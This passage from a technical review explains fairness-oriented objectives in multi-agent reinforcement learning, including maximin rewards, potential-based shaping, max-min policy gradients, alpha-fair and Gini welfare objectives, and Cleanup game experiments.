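The choice matters when an agent could throw a berry to the worst-off member but eats it instead. Eating does not change anyone's well-being, so under the equation the agent receives the full 0.8, only slightly less than the 0.9 for throwing. Under the description it receives 0.4, less than half the reward for throwing. The description's stricter rule also requires more information, because the ethics module has to compute what every available action would have achieved.

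The equation could also penalize agents when no one has done harm, because hunger lowers each agent's well-being at every step and so can lower the minimum. If the module includes hunger in its comparison, the worst-off agent could receive a penalty on each of its turns until it finds food or another agent feeds it.

### Why the size of a change matters

The bonus ignores the size of a change, so an agent could gain reward from a cycle of small rises and one large fall. Suppose the lowest well-being rises from 5 to 6, then to 7 and 8, and falls back to 5 in a single step. An agent credited with all four changes gains 1.2 from the rises and loses 0.4 from the fall, a net gain of 0.8, although nobody is better off than at the start. It could in principle repeat the cycle indefinitely. This follows from the formula, and Woodgate and colleagues report no agent that exploited it.

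Other shaped rewards have caused this problem in practice. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that were not potential-based. A potential-based bonus has the form

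F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The potential Φ is a fixed number for each state, and γ is the discount factor. If Φ is 0.4 times the lowest well-being and there is no discounting, the three rises in the example still add 1.2, but the fall now subtracts 1.2. Wiewiora (2003) explains that no cycle of states can produce a net gain with such a bonus.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) extended the theory to several agents in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. They proved that a potential-based bonus leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged if the potential is zero when an episode ends. Any other bonus that depends only on the states before and after a step may change the equilibria in some games.

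This guarantee doesn't help a designer who wants agents to share food they would otherwise keep. If the lowest well-being is 8 at the end of an episode, the potential drops from 3.2 to 0 and the agent loses 3.2. Over the whole episode, its bonuses add up to the same amount whatever it did, so they give it no lasting reason to help. Garrido-Merchán points out that rewarding one agent when another does well changes the game, which is the purpose of the bonus in RAWL·E.

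A designer could keep the potential-based formula but leave out the drop to zero at the end. Without discounting, the bonuses would then add up to 0.4 times the overall rise in the lowest well-being, so agents would be rewarded for a lasting improvement but not for repeatedly lowering and restoring it. The factor of 0.4 would probably need adjusting, because one berry can change well-being by several units.

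Deaths could create another loophole. Woodgate and Ajmeri's follow-up counts only living agents, so if the weakest of four agents dies and the others each have a well-being of 9, the minimum rises to 9. A formula that compares the minimum before and after would count the death as an improvement. Assigning dead agents a well-being of zero would prevent this.

### The need to observe everyone's well-being

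A RAWL·E agent needs information about every other agent's well-being at every step. A simulation can supply this, but a robot cannot look up a person's well-being, and companies may not want their machines to share such data. Woodgate and Ajmeri leave inferring well-being from local information to future work.

Estimating others' well-being would also complicate the theory. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee assumes a potential that stays fixed over time, but an agent still learning to make these estimates would change its potential as it trained.

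An earlier proposal replaces observed well-being with expectations about the future. In Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, the learning agent finishes its task first, and other agents with fixed policies then act in the world it leaves behind. The learner does not need to know exactly what they want, but it has a set of possible value functions for each one, with probabilities. A value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state. When the learner finishes, it receives

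γ × the lowest, over agents, of (caring coefficient × expected return)

The caring coefficient is meant to set how much an agent counts. Suppose agent B's return will be 8 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 6, and agent C's will be 5. With coefficients of 1, C is the worst off and the learner receives 5 before discounting. If B's coefficient is one half, B's average is scaled to 3 and the formula treats B as the worst off. Lowering an agent's coefficient can therefore increase its influence on the learner's reward, which is the opposite of the effect in a sum.

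Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose rewarding the learner with the lowest return that any possible value function allows, which in this example is 4. This version guards against bad luck, while the other version protects the worst-off agent. Rawls drew the same distinction between choosing under uncertainty and distributing fairly. Neither version requires monitoring well-being, but someone has to supply plausible value functions and their probabilities.

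### Helping by widening choices

A helper may not need to know another agent's goals if it can keep that agent's options open. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to maximise the choice available to another agent, the leader. They measured choice by the number of states the leader could reach within a set number of steps, by how evenly its probable future states were spread, or by how varied its next action was.

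In one grid world, the leader could reach an apple only through a door that stayed open while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there, although they received no reward for the apple. When the researchers put the apple in a dead end, helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because a dead end offers few choices. Helpers that looked further ahead stayed out of the way.

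The method also worked in harder games. When two agents had to cooperate to pick up apples, the leader did about as well as it did with a helper trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, pursuers caught the leader less often than when its helpers were trained on its reward, perhaps because the leader's choice changes at every moment while captures are rare. In both games, however, the researchers calculated choice directly from the leader's policy, so training the helpers required inside information about the leader's behaviour, though not its goals.

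Giving one agent more choices can leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put an assistant, the user it served and a bystander in small grids with movable boxes. They measured empowerment, the influence of an agent's actions on its future states. The bystander had less empowerment with a trained assistant than with one that acted at random in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

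The lowest rate, 27%, and the highest, 96%, both came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander. The rate was 27% when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment and 96% when it inferred the user's goal and worked towards that. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed to go to that spot.

Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both agents' empowerment. They tested this joint objective in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less. A sum also allows a large gain for the user to outweigh the bystander's loss. Maximising the lower of the two empowerment values would be closer to RAWL·E, though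 the assistant would still need to know what the bystander can do.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) addresses the problem of observation more directly. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees happen to others. An agent that has learned that eating an apple is worth 1 can credit another agent with 1 when it sees that agent eat one. During training, each agent still receives the others' observations and actions, but not their rewards.

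The researchers tested this in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. The agents were inequity-averse, meaning they lost reward for being ahead of or behind the others. Five agents that estimated the others' rewards collected more apples than five that received the true rewards, and the poorest agent's return was more than twice as high. Each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

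The reward estimates may be only part of the reason the agents using them did well. Those agents also considered how much another agent could expect to earn later, so they judged an agent that had just cleaned the river to be better off than its recent rewards implied. The agents with true rewards had no such look-ahead. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted each agent's view to the area around it, the look-ahead became misleading and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed, even though the reward estimates remained accurate.

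Judging others by one's own rewards is also less reliable when agents value apples differently. An agent that values apples at 1 will credit everyone else with 1 per apple, and so may misjudge who is worst off. In a test where two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, the method still left the poorest agent better off than using the true rewards did, at a similar group total. But agents given the true rewards did not divide the apples according to value either, so the test does not show how much harm such mistakes would do.

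## Algorithms that maximise the lowest expected return directly

A designer who controls every agent's policy can change the goal of training instead of changing the rewards, as a minimum reward or a bonus for raising the minimum does. The algorithm then tracks each agent's return separately and searches for the policy that maximises the lowest expected return. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023) developed several such algorithms in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*.

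A Markov decision process is the standard model of an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In Ju and colleagues' version, a central controller chooses the actions, and each agent receives its own rewards. One of their examples is two jobs that compete for a single machine. Suppose job A earns 10 when it gets the machine and job B earns 2. A controller that maximises the total always picks A, so B never gets the machine. The controller maximises the lowest expected return by picking A one time in six and B the rest of the time, so that each job earns about 1.67 on average.

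The total return is easier to maximise than the lowest return because a program can plan backwards from the last step. The best action in a state is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and later value, whatever happened before. This rule, the Bellman equation, fails for the minimum. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which one party has already collected 10 and the other nothing. The next action can add either 0 and 10, or 5 and 5. The first option is fairer overall because it ends with 10 and 10 instead of 15 and 5, but a program that counts only future rewards would rate the second as fairer.

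### The max-min policy gradient

For large environments, Ju and colleagues use a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy's parameters (the weights of a neural network, for instance) in small steps. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record every agent's rewards.
2. Add up each agent's rewards in each episode, and average these returns over the batch.
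3. Find the agent with the lowest average.
4. For each episode, compute the change in the parameters that would make the chosen actions more likely, and multiply it by that agent's return in the episode.
5. Average the results over the batch and move the parameters a small step in that direction.

In symbols, if i is the agent found in step 3, the update is

new parameters = old parameters + step size × average of [Rᵢ × Σₕ ∇ log π(aₕ | sₕ)]

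Here Rᵢ is agent i's return in an episode, and π(aₕ | sₕ) is the probability of the action taken at step h.

Suppose agent A's returns in three episodes are 9, 10 and 11, and agent B's are 1, 5 and 3. B has the lower average, so the algorithm ignores A's returns and weights the actions in each episode by B's return, which gives those in the second episode five times as much weight as those in the first. If B's average rises above A's in a later round, the algorithm switches to A's returns. It can also handle ties for last place, which stall learning when the reward is the minimum return, by raising the tied agents' returns in turn.

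The method depends on correctly identifying the weakest agent in step 3. With few episodes, bad luck can make the wrong agent look weakest, and the whole policy then changes to help that agent. Ju and colleagues call their gradient estimate unbiased, but they define this as approaching the true value as the number of episodes grows, which does not rule out this error in a small batch. They do not prove that the policy gradient converges, or how quickly.

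### The method with guarantees

The proofs concern a different algorithm, Online FairMARL, which avoids the Bellman equation by choosing, for every step of the episode, how often the controller should be in each state and take each action there. An agent's expected return is then the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the frequency of its state and action. Finding the frequencies that maximise the lowest expected return is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently. The frequencies also determine the policy. If the controller should spend 40% of all its time in a state and 10% of all its time taking a certain action there, it takes that action on a quarter of its visits to the state.

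At first, the controller doesn't know the rewards or where its actions lead. It estimates both from past episodes and puts a margin of error around each estimate, which is wide for actions it has rarely tried. It then plans as if every reward were at the top of its range and the environment behaved as favourably as the margins allow. This optimism makes it try unfamiliar actions. If the results are worse than it assumed, its estimates fall and it stops choosing those actions.

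Ju and colleagues measure performance by regret, the sum of the shortfalls across episodes. An episode's shortfall is the gap between the highest achievable value of the lowest expected return and its value under the policy used. They prove that, with high probability, regret after K episodes grows no faster than about √K. Running four times as many episodes therefore doubles the bound on regret and halves the bound on the average shortfall per episode.

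For the minimum, the main part of the bound does not grow with the number of agents, because if the controller's estimate of each agent's return is off by at most 1, its estimate of the lowest return is off by at most 1, however many agents there are.

Another version learns from a fixed set of past data and can't try anything new, so it plans with pessimistic rewards instead. Its guarantee is strong only if the data cover the situations that the best policy would visit.

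The experiments used a tiny environment with two states, two actions, two agents and three steps per episode, which allows only 32 deterministic policies from a fixed starting state. Ju and colleagues drew the rewards at random between 0.15 and 0.95. Averaged over ten runs, Online FairMARL came very close to the best possible value after about 550 episodes. The policy gradient was nearly optimal within 20,000 episodes (1,000 rounds of 20). The charts plot only the value of the fair objective, so they don't show how much the group total fell or whether one of the two agents lost out.

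### Changing the weights after every episode

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound of the same size for the minimum with a similar optimistic method. They also proposed a second algorithm, Lagrange-Maximin, which turns the problem into a game between a learner and an adversary:

1. The adversary gives each agent a weight.
2. The learner chooses a policy for one episode and receives the weighted sum of the agents' rewards, with an adjustment for a target return.
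3. The adversary receives a loss that is low if the agents with large weights earned little, so it learns to shift weight towards agents with low returns.

The weights stay fixed during an episode, so the learner faces an ordinary problem with a single reward. In the machine example, the adversary's best weights are 1/6 for job A and 5/6 for job B. Giving the machine to A is then worth 10 × 1/6 and giving it to B is worth 2 × 5/6, so both choices are worth 5/3. With any other weights, the learner would earn more by giving the machine to one of the jobs, and the adversary would move weight to the other.

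The learner can reach a fair result by having the jobs take turns. If A gets the machine in one episode out of six and B in the other five, each job earns 10 in total, though one job earns nothing in each episode. Mandal and Gan therefore use a weaker form of regret for this algorithm, which adds up each agent's expected returns over all episodes before taking the minimum. The six episodes have no shortfall by this measure, but a shortfall of 1.67 each by the original one. The weaker measure is suitable if only long-run returns matter. It also improves the regret bound by a factor equal to the length of an episode.

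When each agent takes its own actions, the controller has to choose among joint actions, as in the centrally controlled foraging groups. Mandal and Gan note that the computing time and regret of both methods then grow exponentially with the number of agents. The regret bound contains the square root of the number of joint actions, so if each agent has four moves, going from four agents to eight multiplies this square root by 16.

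### The lowest expected return and the expected lowest return

Returns can be fair on average over many episodes but very unequal within individual episodes. Suppose two agents want one indivisible prize worth 1. The controller can toss a coin for it or choose another plan that gives each agent 0.3 for certain.

| Plan | Expected returns | Lowest expected return | Expected lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
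| Coin toss for the prize | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 each for certain | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The lowest expected return is the smallest of the agents' average returns, while the expected lowest return is the average of the smallest return in each episode. The coin toss is better by the first measure but worse by the second, because one agent always gets nothing. The first measure is never lower than the second. In the earlier example of ten agents that each succeed 96% of the time, the lowest expected return is 96% and the expected lowest return is 66.5%.

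Ju and colleagues' algorithms maximise the lowest expected return, as does Mandal and Gan's main method. Lagrange-Maximin also averages over the different policies used during training. A minimum reward computed at the end of each run, like the fitness of the evolved foraging agents, is meant to raise the expected lowest return instead.

The choice of objective also determines whether randomness can help. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies* shows that for fairness measures applied to expected returns, a random policy can beat every deterministic one. With the indivisible prize, any fixed choice of winner leaves one agent with an expected return of 0, while a random choice can give both agents a positive expected return. Randomness has no such advantage under the expected lowest return, because a random mixture of plans scores the average of their values, which cannot exceed the value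 of the best plan.

Recent work mostly applies fairness to expected returns, as in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026), *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *FairDICE* (2025). In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that only this approach can guarantee fair treatment, and that averaging a fairness score over episodes cannot. But their own method rewards each action for how much it improves the fairness of the totals collected so far in the episode. Their theorem shows that these rewards add up to the measure they reject, the average fairness score of completed episodes.

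The argument is also too general. If the same agents take part in thousands of episodes, good and bad luck even out, and there is little reason to give up a coin toss worth 0.5 on average for a guaranteed 0.3. The lowest return within each episode matters more if there is only one episode, or if an agent cannot survive an episode without food.

### From the total to the minimum

A designer who finds the minimum too strict can choose an objective between it and the total. One family of such objectives, which comes from research on sharing capacity in communication networks, adds up a function of each agent's return x:

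U(x) = x^(1−α) / (1−α), or log x if α = 1

Here α is the fairness exponent. The objective is the plain total at 0 and approaches the minimum as the exponent goes to infinity. A small gain for an agent with return x counts with weight 1/x^α. For two agents with returns of 10 and 2, the weights are:

| Fairness exponent | Weight for the agent with 10 | Weight for the agent with 2 | Share of the weight on the agent with 2 |
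|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 96% |
| Towards infinity | – | – | 100% |

When the exponent is 1, maximising the objective is the same as maximising the product of the returns, known as Nash social welfare. When the exponent is 2, the objective ranks outcomes in the same order as the harmonic mean of the returns.

The machine example shows what a higher exponent can do to the total:

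| Fairness exponent | How often job A gets the machine | A's expected return | B's expected return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 31% | 3.09 | 1.38 | 4.47 |
| Towards infinity | 17% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |

Each unit B gains lowers A's return by five, so the total falls. The total need not fall in a task where the most productive plan also gives the agents equal returns, as in the foraging room.

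The exponent works only with positive returns, since an agent with a return of 0 would have infinite weight. Ju and colleagues' regret bound also grows without limit as the smallest possible return approaches 0, because it contains the factor 1/ε^α, where ε is that return and α is the exponent. In their simulation ε is 0.3, so the factor is 3.3 when α is 1 and 11 when α is 2. They write that the factor decreases as α grows, which is true only if ε is above 1. The bound for the minimum itself does not contain this factor.

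Another family, the generalised Gini welfare function, weights returns by rank. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest, multiplies the lowest by the largest weight, the next by a smaller or equal weight, and so on, then adds the results. It equals the minimum when all the weight is on the lowest return, and the mean when the weights are equal. For returns of 10 and 2, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. The weaker agent's gains count four times as much as the stronger agent's, and still would if the returns were 10 and 9.9. The fairness exponent would give those two returns almost equal weights.

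The Harvest study's combined figure, the group total multiplied by 1 minus the Gini index, also belongs to this family. For four agents, it equals four times the Gini welfare with weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, applied from the lowest score to the highest. Scores of 10, 8, 6 and 2 again give 19.5.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment* tests training on Gini welfare with a single agent that gathers four kinds of crop, where fairness means balance between the crops. With the learning algorithm PPO, the lowest crop return rose from almost 0 to 52, while the total fell from 700 to 483. With two other algorithms, A2C and DQN, the lowest return stayed near 0 under the same objective. A fair objective therefore guarantees little if the learning algorithm cannot find policies that satisfy it.

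Mandal and Gan compared the objectives against four general requirements. One is that an objective must prefer an outcome in which some agent gains and none loses. The minimum fails this requirement because it ranks returns of 2 and 8 no higher than returns of 2 and 6. Another requirement implies that changing the units of one agent's rewards should not change which policy is best. Suppose one policy gives agents A and B returns of 4 and 2, and another gives them 3 and 3. The minimum favours the second policy. But if A's rewards are divided by ten, the first policy gives 0.4 and 2, the second gives 0.3 and 3, and the minimum favours the first. Only the product, or an objective that ranks policies the same way, meets all four requirements.

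The requirement about units is reasonable when nobody knows how to compare the agents' rewards. When every agent gathers the same food, a designer can compare their rewards directly and may want the objective to take that comparison into account. Maximising the product also gives the weakest agent some protection. Mandal and Gan prove that, with n agents, this policy gives each agent at least 1/n of what it would get under the policy that maximises the minimum. In the machine example, job B gets 1 instead of 1.67.

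### Separate policies with a shared fair objective

In June 2026, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues applied the fairness exponent to groups in which each agent has its own policy, so no single table or network has to cover all joint actions (*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*). The agents all train on the same fair objective and update their policies one at a time in random order, each accounting for the updates before its own.

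The algorithm is based on the advantage of an action, which measures how much better an agent can expect to do after that action than it does on average. Xu and colleagues add up the advantages for all agents after dividing each one by a power of that agent's expected return:

fair advantage = Σⱼ (advantage for agent j) / (ν + expected return of agent j)^α

The small constant ν keeps the denominator above zero. Suppose two agents have expected returns of 10 and 2, the exponent is 1 and ν is negligible. An action that gains 1 for the stronger agent and loses 0.3 for the weaker has a fair advantage of 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05. The algorithm therefore makes the action less likely, even though it would raise the total return by 0.7.

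The expected returns in the denominator are those at the start of the episode, so the weights don't change during an episode. This also puts the objective between the two measures of the minimum, because it uses the expected returns for each starting state separately and then averages the results. Suppose the prize starts next to agent A in half of the episodes and next to agent B in the rest, and only the nearer agent can reach it. Each agent's return averages 0.5 over all episodes, but the objective approaches 0 as the exponent grows, because in every starting state one agent's expected return is 0.

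Xu and colleagues prove that no round of updates lowers the fair objective, that its value converges, and that every policy combination the process can settle on is a Nash equilibrium for the shared objective. Such an equilibrium may not be the group's best solution. In the stag hunt, two hare hunters get 2 each. If one switches to the stag, the payoffs become 0 and 3, which is worse at every fairness exponent, so the pair can remain stuck hunting hares.

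The proof also requires positive, bounded rewards and agents that can observe the full state. The two practical versions, based on the algorithms HATRPO and HAPPO, replace the exact updates with approximations.

Xu and colleagues tested both versions in Harvest and Clean Up with exponents of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In Harvest, the fair agents seemed to collect slightly more apples than agents trained on the group total and to divide them more equally. A higher exponent generally meant a lower Gini index, except for the HAPPO version at 1.5. FMAPPO, an earlier fair algorithm without such guarantees, matched the HATRPO version on both measures, but it collected more apples than the HAPPO version and divided them less equally. In Clean Up, the fair agents had hardly any advantage in total, and FMAPPO seemed to do better.

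The agents in Harvest could also zap one another, which sent the target to a random place. By the end of training they had almost stopped zapping, except under ordinary HAPPO and its fair version with exponent 0.5. They also learned to keep enough apples growing to last all 500 steps.

These results don't show that a fair objective reliably increases the total. The shaded bands in the paper's charts show how much results varied within a stretch of training, not between repeated runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

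While tuning the algorithms, Xu and colleagues found that performance fell significantly at exponents above 1. In Clean Up, the HAPPO version with exponent 1.5 had sharp drops in the number of apples collected. They explain that this happens because the successful agents' weights shrink towards zero, so training depends almost entirely on the agents that are learning worst. With their setting of ν = 0.1, an agent with an expected return of 0 has about 100 times the weight of an agent with a return of 10 at exponent 1, and about 1,000 times at exponent 1.5. Any error in estimating the weaker agent's advantage then dominates the update. Allowing only smaller policy changes per update partly solved the problem.

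This loss has a different cause from the one in the machine example, where the fairest policy earns less. In Harvest and Clean Up, the agents may have failed to learn a policy that was both fair and productive. The experiments stopped at an exponent of 1.5, so they provide little evidence about exponents that closely approximate the true minimum.

### What is lost without a coordinating designer

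All these algorithms need someone who can set the goal of every policy and see every agent's rewards. Mandal and Gan assume a central controller, as do Ju and colleagues, who leave decentralised versions to future work. Xu and colleagues give each agent a separate policy, but their training uses estimates of every agent's returns and fixes the order of updates.

Agents with separate policies can do worse than a central controller even when they all share the goal. In one version of the indivisible prize example, neither agent gets the prize if both reach for it. A central controller can toss one coin and send only the winner, which gives each agent an expected return of 0.5. If the agents toss their own coins instead, they both reach for the prize a quarter of the time and both hold back another quarter. Each agent's expected return is then 0.25, and no other pair of independent policies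 gives a higher lowest expected return. To do better, the agents need a signal that both can see, such as a light that shows whose turn it is.

If the agents belong to different people, some owners may not accept the goal. Job A's expected return would fall from 10 to 1.67, so its owner would have good reason to leave the arrangement.

Having each agent apply maximin to its own payoff does not help either. In Garrido-Merchán's prisoner's dilemma, a player who maximises its own guaranteed payoff defects, because defecting guarantees at least 1 while cooperating could yield 0. Two such players get 1 each. A controller that maximises the pair's lowest return chooses mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each.

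## Softer preferences for the worse off in the Cleanup game

When no coordinator can set one goal for the whole group, a designer can still make each agent's objective depend partly on the other agents' results, giving more weight to agents that are doing badly. Researchers often test such objectives in Cleanup because a group can do well in that game while the agents that do the necessary work get no reward.

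### The river and the orchard

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game with five agents on a grid that has a river on one side and an orchard on the other. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Apples grow more slowly as waste collects in the river, and they stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Every episode begins just past that point, so no agent can eat until one cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and the new apples grow in the orchard, where other agents may reach them first. Agents can also fine one another, which takes 50 from the target and 1 from the agent that imposes the fine.

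Hughes and colleagues checked that Cleanup is a social dilemma by making some agents unable to clean and giving the others a small reward for the group's success. An agent earned more by staying in the orchard as long as a few others cleaned, but if every agent stayed there, nobody earned anything.

Later versions of Cleanup changed the rules slightly. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), pollution falls only if at least two agents clean at the same time, so an agent cleaning alone achieves nothing. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which has language models write the agents' policies, each use of the cleaning beam reduces the cleaner's reward by 1.

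Agents could take turns cleaning the river, but walking back and forth uses up steps, so a fixed division of labour may produce more apples. An agent rewarded for the group's total has no reason to avoid such a division.

### Cleaners with nothing to eat

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which each of five agents received its own reward plus the sum of the others' rewards multiplied by a weight between 0 and 2. The best weight was 0.85, and these agents collected more as a group than agents without the extra term. But in every Cleanup solution with a group return above 20, at least one agent ended with a return of 0 or less, so all those solutions would have counted as failures under a reward based on the group's lowest return.

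### Why logarithms favour the worse off

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replaced the total with a sum of logarithms, which corresponds to a fairness exponent of 1. Each agent i maximises

log Vᵢ + α × (sum of log Vⱼ over the other agents)

Here V is the return an agent can expect at the start of an episode, and α is the altruism weight, not the fairness exponent. When α is 0, an agent's objective depends only on its own return, and when α is 1, all agents share the same objective, known as proportional fairness. An outcome is proportionally fair if no alternative brings percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. For example, raising one agent from 20 apples to 25 (a 25% gain) does not justify lowering another from 5 to 3 (a 40% loss), even though the total would rise.

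The logarithm has this effect because its slope at V is 1/V. When a learning algorithm adjusts a policy, the chain rule of calculus gives

change in log V = (change in V) / V

The algorithm therefore divides each agent's gain by the return that agent can already expect.

In Cleanup, a softer preference for the worse off gives the better-off agent the stronger incentive to clean. Suppose agent A expects 20 apples, agent B expects 5, and the altruism weight is 0.7. In A's objective, an apple for itself counts as 1/20 = 0.05 and an apple for B as 0.7/5 = 0.14. A therefore does better by cleaning the river even if it loses two apples and B gains only one. In B's objective, an apple for itself counts as 0.2 and an apple for A as only 0.035, so B does better by cleaning only if A gains almost six apples for each one B loses. If B later overtakes A, the incentives reverse.

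### Seven agents in Cleanup

Xu and colleagues tested the objective with seven agents in the version of Cleanup from Guo and colleagues' test suite. Each agent saw only the area around it and had its own neural networks, which let the agents learn different roles. The researchers kept episodes short, at 100 steps, so that agents that happened to start near the apples would have an advantage.

They first compared the sum of logarithms with the total at an altruism weight of 1, using the algorithm MAPPO:

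| Training objective | Apples per episode | Who ate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of logarithms | About 120 | All seven agents, in similar amounts |
| Total reward | About 40 | Two agents, while the others cleaned or did nothing |

The Gini index was near 0.8 under the total, close to the maximum of 0.86 for seven agents. The five agents that had eaten almost nothing gained the most from switching to the sum of logarithms. The two harvesters may have lost a little, since they had averaged about 20 apples each under the total, compared with about 17 per agent under the sum of logarithms.

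The agents trained to maximise the total collected only a third as many apples as those trained on the sum of logarithms. Their reward would have tripled if they had found the other group's policies. The result is therefore evidence that the sum of logarithms was easier to learn from, not that a fair goal is inherently more productive.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to credit assignment, which is so hard when agents maximize the total that they can settle into useless roles. They argue that dividing by V reduces the influence of the others' rewards. This holds for agents that are doing badly, so the agents with the most left to learn get the clearest individual signal. If such an agent expects 2 apples and a successful companion expects 20, its own gains count ten times as much as its companion's. For the companion, the division instead makes the weaker agent's results count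 more.

The same explanation fits the results at other altruism weights. With the MAPPO version, groups collected the most apples at a weight of 0.7. Full altruism produced the fewest apples and the least equal distribution, probably because the others' rewards still obscured each agent's own contribution. At 0.2, agents had too little reason to clean and the harvest fell. The Gini index stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 throughout. A second algorithm, MAA2C, did best at 0.5, but its training was too unstable to give much weight to the exact figure. Partial sharing also beat full sharing in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

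The threefold difference may not hold elsewhere. Xu and colleagues tested only one game, and they acknowledge that seven agents put little pressure on its supply of apples. They have not proved that training converges to an equilibrium, or shown that MAPPO's usual guarantee of steady improvement still applies with the new objective. The theory also assumes positive rewards, but an agent in Cleanup can go a whole episode without any and so receive an enormous weight.

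They also suggest comparing the method with stronger algorithms trained on the total, such as HAPPO. Some of the same researchers did so in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where the fair agents collected hardly any more apples in this game than agents trained on the total. Much of the original difference may therefore come from comparing the method with a weak algorithm.

### How much altruism cooperation needs

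For simple two-player games, Xu and colleagues calculated the altruism weight at which mutual cooperation becomes stable. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier to test the minimum reward, exploiting a cooperator pays 4, mutual cooperation 3 and being exploited 1. If players add a share of the other's payoff to their own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 4 + α. Cooperation is stable once the weight reaches 0.5. With logarithms, the two sides are log 3 + α log 3 and log 4 + α log 1, so the threshold is

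α = (log 4 − log 3) / (log 3 − log 1) ≈ 0.26

The threshold is lower because the logarithm shrinks the defector's gain relative to the victim's loss. The defector's rise from 3 to 4 adds 0.29, while the victim's fall from 3 to 1 subtracts 1.10.

This calculation assumes that the other player cooperates. Players can still get stuck in mutual defection, which pays 2:

| Added to the player's own payoff | Mutual cooperation is stable from | Mutual defection is stable up to |
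|---|---|---|
| α × the other's payoff | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| α × the other's payoff, with logarithms of both | 0.26 | 1 |
| α × the lower of the two payoffs | 0.5 | Any weight |

Logarithms make cooperation easier to sustain but harder to start. When a player switches to cooperating with a defector, its own reward falls from 2 to 1 and the defector's rises from 2 to 4. These changes are equal in size on a logarithmic scale, so they cancel out only at full altruism. Separate learners could therefore remain in mutual defection at a weight well above 0.26, as they can under the minimum reward.

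With logarithms, the threshold also depends on where the payoff scale starts, so the designer has to decide which outcome counts as zero. Adding 10 to every payoff raises the threshold with logarithms to 0.44 but leaves the threshold without them at 0.5. If the exploited player gets 0, the logarithm of its payoff is minus infinity, and any positive weight is enough.

### Separating altruism from fairness

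The altruism weight determines how much others count, and the logarithm determines how much more the worse off count. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, varied the two separately. In their main Cleanup experiment, each of two agents maximised

(0.3 × own return^ρ + 0.7 × other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ is 1 minus the fairness exponent, so a lower ρ gives the worse-off agent more weight. The paper says inequality is ignored at ρ = 0, but in the formula this happens at ρ = 1. Wei and colleagues set ρ to 0.2, which is a fairness exponent of 0.8. They also made the task harder than usual by having half of all cleaning attempts fail.

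They trained ten pairs under each objective for 50,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Their averages for the total and for equality imply roughly these returns per episode:

| Training objective | Both agents | Better-off agent | Worse-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 191 | 119 |
| Mean reward | 180 | 175 | 5 |
| Individual reward | 120 | 100 | 20 |

Under the mean reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every pair and ended up with less than the poorer of two selfish agents. With altruism and fairness combined, both agents cleaned in nine pairs out of ten, and even the better-off agent earned more than under the mean reward. These pairs cleaned about as often as pairs under the mean reward but earned 60% more for each cleaning action, perhaps because a lone harvester couldn't keep up with the apples. When cleaning attempts always worked, both agents cleaned in only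 six pairs out of ten. One reliable cleaner may be enough for two agents, so there is less to gain from sharing the work.

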